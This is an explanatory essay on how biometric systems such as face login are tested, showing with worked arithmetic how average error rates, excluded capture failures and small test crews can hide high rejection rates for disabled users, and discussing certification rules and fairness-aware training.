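# Average Accuracy, Hidden Failures and Individual Fairness in Testing Biometric Systems for Disabled Users

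## How a biometric system decides, and what disability changes

Biometric systems recognise people, or draw conclusions about them, from their bodies and from the way they move and speak. Examples include phones that unlock for their owner's face, airport gates that compare travellers with their passport photos, and bank telephone lines that check callers' voices. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), defines biometric recognition as the automated recognition of individuals from their biological and behavioural characteristics. The "and" is deliberate, since nobody can fully separate the two. A fingerprint image, for example, depends on both the finger's ridges and how the person places the finger on the glass. Someone with a tremor may therefore produce a blurred image even if their ridges are as distinctive as anyone else's.

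The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) describes three functions of biometric systems. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares them with the stored record for that identity. In identification, the person claims no identity, and the system searches a whole database to find out who they are. In inference, the system estimates what a person is doing or feeling, such as whether a student is paying attention, rather than who they are.

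Who a false match harms depends on how the system is used. When a phone wrongly matches a stranger to its owner, the owner is harmed. A benefits office may search its database to check that an applicant has not already enrolled, and a false match there denies the applicant benefits. Systems that infer a trait, such as emotion, do not match people to records, so their errors are wrong labels. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, expected emotion software to misread autistic people and people whose faces move less because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease. *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues, 2022) summarises the 130 written replies to the White House request. Respondents said that verifying a person by face is much less error-prone than identifying one, and that emotion inference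 lacks a reliable scientific foundation. The synopsis did not check their claims.

### From enrolment to decision

Suppose a woman with facial paralysis, whose left eyelid does not close, sets up face login for her bank account. The app photographs her, extracts numerical features from the photographs and stores them as a template to compare with later images of her. This step, called enrolment, can itself fail. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) counted three groups as failures to enrol: people who cannot present the required feature, people whose images never reach the required quality, and people who get a template but cannot reliably match it when the system tests it.

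Remote identity checks skip the separate enrolment session. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying biometric products, treats the face on the person's identity document as the stored record and a selfie as the new sample. If the woman's paralysis began after her passport photo was taken, the two pictures will differ even if the software works correctly.

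A week later she logs in. The camera has to find a face, and the app has to judge the image good enough and extract features from it. The required quality is a matter of policy, and ISO/IEC note that one system may use a poor fingerprint that another would declare a failure to capture. Their list of possible causes for a failure to acquire includes poor sample quality, deficient algorithms and characteristics "outside the range of the system". The last of these could describe many disabled users.

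The liveness check comes next and tests whether the camera is seeing a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a screen. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) separates active checks, which ask the user to blink, smile or turn the head, from passive ones, which analyse the image itself. If the bank's app asks for a blink of both eyes, the woman fails here, because an eyelid that will not close gives the app much the same evidence as a photograph. Using a definition from the ISO vocabulary, the FIDO Alliance acknowledges that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely departs from its rules.

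If she gets through, the matcher compares her new features with her template and produces a similarity score. The app declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold that somebody chose in advance. According to ISO/IEC, confirming a claim "does not determine truth" and indicates only that the score met a threshold. The final decision also depends on other rules, such as how many attempts the bank allows before it locks the account.

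### What the error rates count

Each stage can fail on its own, so testers record a separate failure rate for each. In the table below, a genuine user is someone who is who they claim to be.

| Rate | What goes wrong | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to enrol (FTE) | The system cannot create a usable stored record | People eligible to enrol, or their enrolment transactions |
| Failure to acquire (FTA) | The system cannot obtain a usable sample from an enrolled person | Attempts to acquire a sample |
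| False non-match rate (FNMR) | The matcher rejects a usable genuine sample | Completed comparisons of people with their own records |
| False match rate (FMR) | The matcher accepts a sample from someone else | Completed comparisons between different people |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | The system turns a genuine user away, for any reason | Genuine attempts |
| False accept rate (FAR) | The system accepts a false claim of identity | Attempts with a false claim |
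| False-negative identification rate | A search misses an enrolled person | Searches for enrolled people |
| False-positive identification rate | A search returns a name for someone who has no record | Searches for people not enrolled |

Test reports often write "mated" for comparisons of a person with their own record and "non-mated" for comparisons between different people.

The false non-match rate (FNMR) covers only completed comparisons. A woman who cannot pass the app's blink check never reaches the matcher, so her failed attempts don't count towards it. The app could have an FNMR of 0.1% and still lock her out every time. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, likewise argues that a highly accurate system remains inaccessible to users who cannot give it a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure.

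FRR comes closer to what the user experiences. Mansfield and Wayman separated matching errors, which testers count over comparisons, from decision errors, which they count over transactions and which include failures to acquire. For verification with a single attempt, the relation is

FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of genuine attempts that yield no usable sample. The other attempts reach the matcher, and the share of those it wrongly rejects is the false non-match rate (FNMR). The overall false rejection rate (FRR) is therefore FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR. With invented numbers, an FTA of 2% and an FNMR of 1% give an FRR of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. If FTA were 60% among people with facial paralysis and the matcher stayed the same, their FRR would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.01, or 60.4%. A better matcher could lower that by at most 0.4 percentage points.

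The formula holds if the tester counts liveness rejections as failures to acquire. If the tester classes them as security events and leaves them out, the reported FRR will be too low, and the error will be largest for the people whom the liveness check rejects most often.

Most systems allow several tries, so a genuine user fails only if every try fails, through any mixture of failed captures and false non-matches. The tries are unlikely to be independent, because a person who could not blink at the first prompt cannot blink at the third. If the failures come from the same people each time, the 60% failure rate above stays at about 60% after three tries. If the tries were independent, three of them would cut that rate to about 22%, and the 3% rate to about 3 in 100,000.

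FRR also leaves out everyone who never enrolled. Including them gives FTE + (1 − FTE) × FRR, the share of all eligible people whom the system fails to serve on a single attempt. ISO/IEC's general testing standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), provides for a "generalized false reject rate" of this kind. Human factors are outside its scope, so a laboratory can follow the standard and report how often capture failed without studying why.

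### Moving the threshold

The matcher's two error rates, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR), depend on the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and a matcher with its threshold at 60 passes one stranger in 100 and rejects one genuine sample in 200. With the threshold at 75, the same matcher might pass only one stranger in 10,000 but reject 3 genuine samples in 100. Testers plot the two rates against each other at every threshold to get a detection error trade-off curve. An FNMR therefore means little without the FMR at the same threshold.

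Whoever sets the threshold is weighing security against access, and certification rules show roughly how the industry weighs them. The stricter of the FIDO Alliance's two accuracy standards for biometric components allows a FAR of at most 0.01% and an FRR of at most 5%, as measured by the laboratory, so the permitted rate of false rejection is 500 times that of false acceptance. There is a sensible reason for the imbalance, since a false acceptance can expose an account, while a false rejection usually means a few seconds' delay and another try. But a person who will fail the next try too is shut out of the service.

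A single threshold is also harder on people whose genuine scores are low. If someone's appearance has changed since enrolment and their genuine scores cluster around 70, they will nearly always pass at a threshold of 60 and hardly ever at 75. Lowering the threshold would help them but allow more false matches. It would not help the woman at the blink check, because she has no score to compare. Image quality has its own cut-off, with a similar trade-off. Mansfield and Wayman warned that stricter quality control can reduce both kinds of matching error but raise the failure-to-acquire rate. A vendor can therefore improve its published matching figures by refusing more people at the camera.

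### Disability as a mismatch

Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, defined disability as a mismatch between what a person needs and the infrastructure available to them. The definition follows the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which disability "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers". A person with an impairment is therefore disabled when they meet something built without them in mind. If the blink test is replaced with a passive liveness check that works for her, the woman with facial paralysis can log in, even though her eyelid has not changed.

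A biometric feature that disables one user can help another. Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Areas of Strategic Visibility* that someone who lacks dexterity may find it easier to unlock a phone with face recognition than with a passcode.

A useful subgroup for testing is a set of users who share a characteristic relevant to the test, and a diagnosis is often the wrong characteristic to use. Some people with Bell's palsy can close both eyes on request and others cannot, so an app that asks users to blink will treat them differently. For this test, people who cannot close both eyes for another reason, such as scarring, belong in the same subgroup as the people with Bell's palsy who cannot.

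Trewin's main argument is that testers cannot simply add disability as another category alongside sex and age, because it has many dimensions and no short list of values. After researchers found much higher error rates for Black women than for white men in commercial face analysis, IBM balanced its training data and, by its own account, reduced the gap by an order of magnitude. But nobody can balance a data set in the same way across every form and degree of impairment. About one person in five in the United States has some disability, according to the Census Bureau estimate that Trewin cites, but very few people in any test may share the same kind and severity of impairment.

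The severity of an impairment can also change within a single day. Guo and colleagues observe that fatigue, or the timing of medication that eases or worsens a tremor, can alter how a person gestures. Someone who enrols in the morning when their symptoms are mild may be rejected that evening when they are worse, and a test with one session per volunteer would miss this. Mankoff and colleagues object to data sets that reduce people to single diagnoses, because two impairments together can have effects that neither has alone. For example, someone with low vision might be able to aim a camera by following spoken prompts, but not if they also have a hearing loss and can't hear the prompts.

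A tester may also have no disability labels with which to form the groups. Trewin cites a field study in which job applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. People who have experienced such discrimination have good reason not to disclose a disability, and US law bars prospective employers from asking applicants about it.

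Some of these difficulties are matters of degree, since age also changes and people combine sex, age and race in ways that a single column hides. But a tester can usually record age as one number, which isn't possible for how a person's face, hands and voice will behave in front of a sensor.

### Where the question came from

Concern about who takes part in biometric tests predates the current debate on fairness. In 2002 Mansfield and Wayman warned that a volunteer test crew may under-represent disabled people and people with unusual features, and suggested selecting volunteers unevenly to keep known problem cases in the test. They treated under-representation as a threat to the accuracy of the test's prediction.

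Trewin, then at IBM's accessibility research group, treated this as a question of discrimination, which she found the machine-learning literature had not yet explored for disability. She reviewed existing definitions of fairness and saw a problem with group fairness, which compares rates across named groups, so testers must know who belongs to each group. She proposed individual fairness as an alternative for some applications. This definition, published by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires that people who are similar for a task receive similar outcomes. A tester can check it without knowing who is disabled, provided someone can define "similar" fairly.

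A year later Guo and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, reviewed face, body, speech and text systems and named the impairments likely to cause problems in each. They offered these as hypotheses and called for others to test them, build benchmark data sets and devise new error measures.

The position statement by Mankoff and colleagues, five academics answering the White House call, brought the two lines together. It is dated January 2021, but the call went out in October 2021 with a deadline of 15 January 2022, so the year is almost certainly an error. The statement criticises aggregate figures, which are single performance numbers for all test users together, because they can hide poor results in small groups, and developers who tune algorithms to maximise them leave the problem in place. It proposes Trewin's individual fairness, with measures of similarity chosen so as not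 to encode bias. The statement reports no experiment and relies heavily on the hypotheses of Guo and colleagues for the ways biometric systems fail disabled people.

Its signatories also thought fairness would not be enough. Following the researchers Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes, they argued that an algorithm can be fair without addressing who builds these systems and who has the power to refuse them. They asked for disabled people to be involved from the start of a project through its evaluation.

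## How an average error rate hides a failing group

The concealment that Mankoff and colleagues object to in aggregate figures comes from simple arithmetic. A group with a share s of N users has sN members, and a system that rejects a fraction r of them rejects rsN people. Adding up the groups and dividing by N gives

overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

In words, the overall rate is the sum of each group's share times its own rate.

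Suppose 100,000 genuine users each try once to log in by face, and 2% of them have impaired facial movement. The system rejects 40% of these 2,000 people and 1% of everyone else. The overall false rejection rate (FRR) is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 1.78%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 98% of genuine users get in on the first try.

The developer then releases a second version, which works better for most people and worse for the small group.

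| Users | Number | Rejected by first version | Rejected by second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired facial movement | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 490 (0.5%) |
| All users | 100,000 | 1,780 (1.78%) | 1,490 (1.49%) |

The average error rate falls even though the system now rejects half the people with impaired facial movement. There are 49 other users for every member of this group, so a drop of half a percentage point in the other users' error rate offsets a rise of up to 24.5 points in the group's. The group's rejection rate could have risen to 64% and the average would still have fallen slightly.

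The second version rejects 290 fewer people, but whether that is a real gain depends on what happens when rejected people try again. Suppose everyone gets three tries, and the small group's failures repeat every time while everyone else's are independent. After three tries, the first version has shut out about 800 people and the second about 1,000, nearly all of them from the small group. The overall rate after three tries therefore rises from 0.8% to 1.0%, so a reader needs to know whether a headline rate counts single attempts or whole transactions.

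The formula also limits each group's rejection rate to at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the people tested. If the overall rate is 0.14%, a group making up 2% of those people can have a rate of at most 7%. But if the group's share is 0.14% or less, the system could reject every member every time. The limit applies only to groups that took part in the test, and only at the share they had in it.

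*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify gender from a face and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the two existing benchmarks it examined, so the average error rate on either depended mostly on lighter-skinned faces.

Averages hide even more when the error is a false match, because a false match involves two people. If a matcher has trouble telling apart people with the same condition, these errors appear only when it compares two of them. If the group makes up 2% of the population, such pairs are 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of random pairs. Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is 5% for those pairs and 0.01% for all others. The overall FMR is then only about 0.012%. Mankoff and colleagues warn that an algorithm may learn to recognise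 a disability instead of the individual, and so let people with similar impairments into each other's data.

Large differences in false matches do occur between other groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the top system as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The exact ratio is uncertain because there is less data on narrow groups, and dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise.

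### Evidence from image captions

Mankoff and colleagues cite "Besmira, 2018" for their claim about aggregate figures. This is *Towards Accountable AI* by Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz (2018), listed under the lead author's first name. The study examines a system that writes photo captions, and doesn't cover biometrics or disabled people. One component of the system lists the objects it detects in a photo, a second writes sentences from that list without access to the photo, and a third picks the best sentence.

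The researchers took 1,000 random images and asked crowd workers whether each caption would satisfactorily describe the image to a visually impaired person. The workers accepted 57.8% of the captions. The researchers then sorted the images into 30 clusters by content, recalculated the rate for each cluster, and published ten as examples. When they clustered the images by objects that workers had named, acceptance ranged from 45.5% for a cluster of men with phones, ties and hats to 100% for vegetables. When they used the system's own detections, it ranged from 32.1% for a cluster of dogs, cats and bears to 90% for surfing. These rates are rough because the clusters averaged only about 33 images each.

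Workers accepted 80% of the captions for images that people had identified as baseball, but only 62.8% for images in which the system had detected baseball, apparently because it often detected baseball where there was none. The way a tester forms a group therefore changes the group's result. In a biometric test, a tester who used the system's face detector to pick out unusual faces would leave out everyone whose face the detector missed.

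Nushi and colleagues also trained simple decision trees to predict which captions would fail. With the objects people had named as input, trees built separately for each cluster were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a single tree built on all the images. The conditions that led to failure evidently differed between kinds of image, so a single list of causes would have missed many of them.

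The paper's most relevant example is a hypothetical medical system that is 95% accurate but makes most of its errors on an under-represented group. If the group were a tenth of the patients and accounted for four-fifths of the errors, the system would be wrong for 40% of the group. The study is good evidence that one average can hide very different results, but it does not show how often biometric systems fail disabled people.

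### Attempts that never reach the matcher

A headline error rate may also leave out the failures that matter most, depending on what the tester divides by. The first version rejected 800 of the 2,000 people with impaired facial movement. Suppose the camera never got a usable sample from 700 of those 800 but got one from everyone else, and the matcher wrongly rejected the remaining 100.

| | Impaired facial movement | Everyone else | All users |
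|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| No usable sample | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Reached the matcher | 1,300 | 98,000 | 99,300 |
| Wrongly not matched | 100 | 980 | 1,080 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 7.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | 40% | 1.0% | 1.78% |

The FNMR excludes the 700 who failed at the camera from both its numerator and its denominator. Even a tester who rightly reports the small group separately will publish 7.7% if the report covers only matching. That is less than a fifth of the true rejection rate, and it makes the problem look moderate.

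The small group also counts for less in the overall figure because it makes up 2% of the users but only 1.3% of the comparisons. If the camera failed to capture anyone in the group, the overall FNMR would improve from 1.1% to 1.0%.

Publishing the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) beside the FNMR is therefore necessary. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) points out that, under the ISO/IEC testing standard, such failures should stay visible. But the overall FTA is also an average, and here it is 0.7% even though the rate in the small group is 35%.

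### People missing from the test

If nobody with impaired facial movement takes part, a test of the first version will give an FRR of about 1.0% instead of 1.78%, and no later analysis of the data can reveal the difference.

A test crew can leave out a disability group without anyone intending to exclude it. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random crew of 25 people would include none of its members about 60% of the time (0.98 to the power of 25), and a crew of 100 would include none about 13% of the time. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets 25 as the minimum crew size for the lower level of face verification certification. It sets recruitment quotas for age, gender and skin tone but not for disability. It also requires volunteers to be familiar with the system and motivated to succeed, so the crew is unlike first-time users who are struggling alone with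 a bank's app.

In a crew this small, one person can decide the outcome. If the product rejects one of 25 volunteers every time and never rejects the others, the FRR is 4%. The limit at this level is 7%, but the FIDO Alliance compares it with an upper confidence bound, which the laboratory calculates by repeatedly resampling the crew. That bound would be 8%, so the product would fail. The same product would pass easily if the laboratory recruited somebody else in that volunteer's place.

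The rules also tell the laboratory to add another volunteer for each one who fails to enrol. In the programme for phones and similar devices, a volunteer fails to enrol if the system cannot create a stored record for them in three enrolment transactions. Che describes a phone owner with a small, receding jaw who gave up on face registration because the phone kept asking them to raise their chin. A certification test would have dropped that person from the count before their first login. The laboratory has to record such failures, but the certification criteria set no maximum for them. The risk is lower for remote identity checks, which enrol people from an identity document, because someone who cannot take an acceptable selfie stays in the count.

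Laboratories may exclude data only for reasons set in advance and unrelated to the comparison scores, so they cannot delete a volunteer's poor results as outliers. This rule protects unusual users, including disabled people. Guo and colleagues warn that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the evaluation data include them.

### Reading iProov's 0.14%

iProov sells a remote identity check called Dynamic Liveness, which compares a live face with the photograph on a passport or driving licence. The FIDO Alliance's *IDV Face Verification L1R1 Certificate* (2024), valid until January 2028, lists an FRR of 0.14%, a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.021% and no successful attacks with fake faces. It gives neither the number of people tested nor a rate for any group, and so no rate for people with facial differences. The entry in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products*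 repeats the three rates, again without a breakdown.

The certification rules supply some of the details missing from the certificate. The published version, which is lightly revised from the one named on the certificate, counts a transaction as a false rejection if the system rejects the user or if every attempt fails to yield a usable sample. The 0.14% therefore includes failures at the camera and avoids the denominator problem.

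The size of the test crew has to be inferred. With the minimum of 25 people making ten transactions each, a single rejection would give a rate of 0.4%. If 0.14% is simply the share of transactions rejected, the laboratory must have run at least about 700, which at ten each means about 70 people. iProov (2024) announced "no less than 10,000 tests", but these may not all have been logins by genuine users, since the minimum programme alone includes 2,100 attempts with fake faces.

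If everyone in a crew of n people makes the same number of transactions, one person who fails every time adds 1/n to the FRR. With an FRR of 0.14%, either the crew had at least about 700 people or nobody in it failed every time. This is good evidence that the product works for people like those tested. But a random crew of 70 has about a one in four chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and the certificate does not show whether anyone with facial paralysis or scarring took part.

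The product may well suit such users. According to iProov's *Certifications*, a user only has to look at the device, which should help someone who cannot blink on request. The company states that its products conform to web accessibility guidelines and that this ensures users with disabilities can complete the process. It publishes no measured rate to support the claim that they can, and conforming to guidelines for web content cannot show how often a camera accepts a particular face.

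The same page also lists a 1.3% rejection rate for legitimate users of Dynamic Liveness, about nine times the certified FRR, from a test of resistance to images injected directly into the data stream. The two figures need not conflict, because the two tests differ and define errors differently. But a buyer who sees only one could get the wrong impression, and neither figure has a breakdown for facial differences.

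At launch, the FIDO Alliance said the programme assessed performance across skin tone, age and gender, but the rules make separate results for those groups optional. The option requires 245 people and an FRR below 6% in each group. A group could therefore have an FRR more than 40 times iProov's headline rate and still pass. A vendor, the laboratory and the FIDO Alliance can also agree to evaluate other characteristics, so a vendor could request a separate result for facial paralysis.

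### What averages are good for

The main argument for a single figure is that it lets buyers compare products. The FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* argues that open standards and certification set a clear benchmark and remove much duplicated testing. Its product list allows some comparisons. Aware's product has an FRR of 3.60% and an FAR of 0.33%, both higher than iProov's. Candour's has an FRR of 4.40% but an FAR of 0.00%, so its higher rejection rate may partly reflect a stricter threshold.

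These comparisons are less exact than they look, because a different laboratory tested each product. Aware's test used face images transferred electronically from the document, whereas the other two used photographs of the document. Test conditions can matter more than the choice of product. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system at matching mugshots missed about one genuine match in 500, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa images. Even a well-run comparison ranks products only for the average user. In the worked example, the second version has the better headline figure for a single attempt, but the first is the better choice for anyone with impaired facial movement.

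An average over all users is also more precise than a rate for a small group. With 100,000 users, the 95% margin of error on the overall 1.78% is less than 0.1 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 people, the small group would have 20 members, and the margin on its 40% would be about 21 points. Small differences in such a group are therefore a poor basis for ranking products. The group's result is still worth reporting, because even 20 people are enough to distinguish a rejection rate of 40% from one of 1%, and the overall average, however precise, doesn't show how errors are distributed among users.

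The security argument is the strongest. Rejection rates, whether for one group or for all users, are comparable only at a common threshold, or at least a common false match rate. The FIDO Alliance requires the laboratory to keep the threshold fixed and to use the same one in the optional group evaluation.

The area under the ROC curve, a popular headline figure, averages a matcher's success over every possible false match rate (FMR) from 0 to 1. Of that range, 99.9% lies above an FMR of 0.1%, where few secure systems operate. Ahmed and Imtiaz compared two face matchers on 59,489 pairs of images of the same person and two million pairs of different people. FaceNet had the larger area, but ArcFace recognised more same-person pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, and both differences were statistically significant. A buyer who relied on the area would have chosen the worse matcher for a system set to that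 FMR.

An overall FRR at a stated threshold is still useful for planning. An operator who expects 100,000 single attempts can estimate from the 1.78% rate that about 1,780 people will need another try or another way to gain access. To learn who those people are, the operator needs each group's FRR at the same threshold, the number of people tested in each group, and separate counts of those who failed to enrol or to give a usable sample. A single rate for all disabled users would not be enough, because it would average people who fail for different reasons with people who do not fail at all.

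## How tuning a system to the average makes the gap last

Suppose a bank has to choose between two designs for its face login. As before, 2,000 of its 100,000 genuine users have impaired facial movement, and each user tries to log in once.

| Users | Rejected by design A | Rejected by design B |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired facial movement (2,000) | 800 (40%) | 500 (25%) |
| Everyone else (98,000) | 980 (1%) | 1,372 (1.4%) |
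| All users (100,000) | 1,780 (1.78%) | 1,872 (1.87%) |

Design B lets in 300 more people from the minority but turns away 392 more from the majority, so a team that goes by the average will choose A. Because the majority is 49 times as large, the minority would have to gain more than 19.6 percentage points to outweigh the majority's loss of 0.4, and it gains only 15. The team can make this choice without any ill will toward disabled people, or without even knowing that the group exists.

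A team that measured whole transactions of three tries would choose B, because A shuts out about 0.8% of users and B about 0.5%, under the earlier assumptions about repeated failures.

The same arithmetic is at work when a developer trains a model. The developer defines a loss, which is a number for how wrong the model is on one example, and a program adjusts the model step by step to lower the average loss. This standard method is called empirical risk minimisation. Training settles where no small adjustment lowers the average any further, which for these two groups means

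0.98 × (change in majority's loss) + 0.02 × (change in minority's loss) = 0

Training would not make an adjustment that cut the minority's loss by 40 units for each unit it added to the majority's, because the average loss would rise. Guo and colleagues expected objectives of this kind to neglect disabled people but did not test this. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for a small group.

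Gaps between average and worst-group accuracy are easy to find in other tasks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model trained in the standard way to tell whether people in celebrity photos have blond hair. The model was right 94.9% of the time overall, but only 47.7% of the time in the worst-served of four groups formed by hair colour and gender.

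Competition between groups explains only part of the gap. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no trade-off between the groups' training losses. The network still does badly on the small group because what it learned from that group's few examples does not carry over to new ones.

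Face recognition studies show directly that a better average need not narrow the gap between groups. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller and a larger network by the same method, on data balanced across four ethnic groups. On one test set, the larger network lowered the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 25.9% to 24.7%, but inequality between the groups' FNMRs rose from 0.135 to 0.157 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal rates. The average difference between two groups therefore rose from about 7.0 to 7.7 percentage points. On two other test sets, the average also improved while inequality grew. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) likewise found that training methods that raised accuracy on blurry images did not systematically reduce differences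 in the false match rate (FMR) between ethnic groups. Neither study looked at disability.

### Other steps that push the same way

Developers usually clean their data before training, and samples far from the rest look like mistakes. Trewin warned that machine learning often treats such outliers as noise, and Mankoff and colleagues argue that disabled people are especially exposed to this because their data vary so much. Suppose a filter drops the 1,000 most unusual of 100,000 training samples, and half of those come from the 2% group. That group loses a quarter of its data, while the majority loses about 0.5%. The majority now outnumbers the small group 65 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, and only the less unusual samples remain. Neither paper measures how often this happens in practice.

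A similar filter can run while people use the system. Guo and colleagues note that many services treat unusual timing as a sign of a bot or spammer, but that people may be slow because they use a screen reader, have limited movement or have dyslexia. In a banking app, such a fraud flag would block a genuine user and record the attempt as a suspected attack. If the developer later trained on those records, the next model would classify slow users as attackers. The risk of flagging is a hypothesis, and the effect on the next model is an inference.

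Developers also prefer simple models because complex ones tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Trewin observes that including outliers makes the learning task harder and the model more complex. A more complex model that halved the small group's rejection rate, from 40% to 20%, would lower the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might reasonably decide the extra complexity was not worth it.

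The last of these steps is to set one threshold for everybody. A face matcher compares sets of numerical features called embeddings. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) explain that groups with little training data occupy sparse regions of the embedding space, where the same score can imply a different chance of a true match than it does elsewhere. With a threshold that suits the majority, the system then turns away too many genuine users from these groups or lets in too many strangers.

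Brown and Russell also tested separate thresholds for each ethnic group. With one matcher, at an overall FMR of 0.1%, these cut the FNMR from 29.2% to 25.9% on one test set but made almost no difference on another. Outside biometrics, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that with separate thresholds no group was consistently the worst served. The group that most often came last did so in 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% for an even split among four groups. Separate thresholds would be difficult to use for disabled users because the system would have to identify each person's group at login, either by asking about impairments or by guessing them.

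### When the people a system fails stop using it

So far the mix of users has stayed fixed. Hashimoto and colleagues let it change. In their model, developers retrain the system in rounds on data from its current users, and the number of users in each group follows the rule

n(next) = n(now) × ν(R) + b

Here n is the expected number of users in the group, R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the fraction who stay at that loss, and b is the number of newcomers in each round. The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises. If that fraction holds steady, the group settles at b / (1 − ν) users, the size at which newcomers replace those who leave.

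Suppose 980 majority users and 20 minority users join in each round. If 99% of each group stays each round, the majority settles at 980 / 0.01, or 98,000, and the minority at 20 / 0.01, or 2,000. The minority then makes up 2% of users, the same as its share of newcomers. If only 60% of the minority stays each round, it settles at 20 / 0.4, or 50 people, about 0.05% of users. Starting from 2,000, it falls to about 200 after five rounds and about 60 after ten.

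The average improves while this happens. If the system goes on rejecting 1% of the majority and 40% of the minority, the overall rejection rate falls from 1.78% to 1.02%, although the software is no better for anyone. The trade-off in the next round of training also favors the majority far more, because there are now 1,960 majority users for each remaining minority user. Even a redesign that let in all 50 of those remaining users would not improve the average if it raised the majority's rejection rate by more than 0.02 percentage points.

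A group does not have to start out small for this to happen. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each gained 1,000 newcomers a round and lost members in proportion to their error rates. At first, standard training found a single classification rule that served both groups well. Then one group lost a few members by chance, and the next model fitted the other group slightly better. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in the illustrated example the group had almost disappeared after 500.

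Even when a system starts out treating two groups equally, that balance can be unstable. In a simple case, the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, the model must give everyone the same number, and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. Answering 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if the fraction of each group that stays is e^(−R), where R is that group's loss, any slight difference in group size grows until the model serves only one group.

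That study did not test biometric systems, and the loop depends on two conditions that such systems do not always meet: rejected users must be free to leave, and the developer must retrain on data from those who remain. A phone owner can switch off face unlock, but someone claiming benefits may have to keep trying. Failure to enrol could remove people from the data sooner than the loop would, since a person who never enrols supplies no login data.

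### Penalising the gap

One remedy is to change what training aims for. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that keep differences between groups within set limits. Their method adds a charge for each limit the classifier breaks:

objective = error + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − limitₖ)

The program alternates between two steps. It raises the penalty λₖ on each gap limit that the current classifier exceeds, then trains a new classifier on examples reweighted so that mistakes widening those gaps count more. It stops when neither step can improve its result by more than a small amount. The final system picks at random among the classifiers trained along the way. The method needs group labels for the training data but not when people use the system. Developers can instead constrain training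 so that similar people receive similar outcomes, which requires a rule for similarity rather than group labels.

If the gap in rejection rates were limited to 25 percentage points, design A would fail with a gap of 39 points and design B would pass with 23.6. But the developer may have no design like B. The developer could still meet the limit by making A worse for the majority, so that it rejects 15% of them and still rejects 40% of the minority. This change helps nobody and raises the overall rejection rate to 15.5%. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down.

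Meta changed how it delivers advertisements to millions of people to comply with a legal settlement over discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the compliance measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for how many people should see them.

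Fairness methods can help the worse-off group, though often at the better-off group's expense. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 32 prediction tasks that each involved one protected characteristic, such as predicting income or credit risk from tables of personal data. The methods significantly raised the rate of favourable decisions for the worse-off group in 64% of the 256 combinations of method and task, and lowered it for the better-off group in 52%. Earlier studies of image and language tasks, which Chen and colleagues summarise, had instead found levelling down, where fairness methods lowered performance for the better-off without helping the worse-off.

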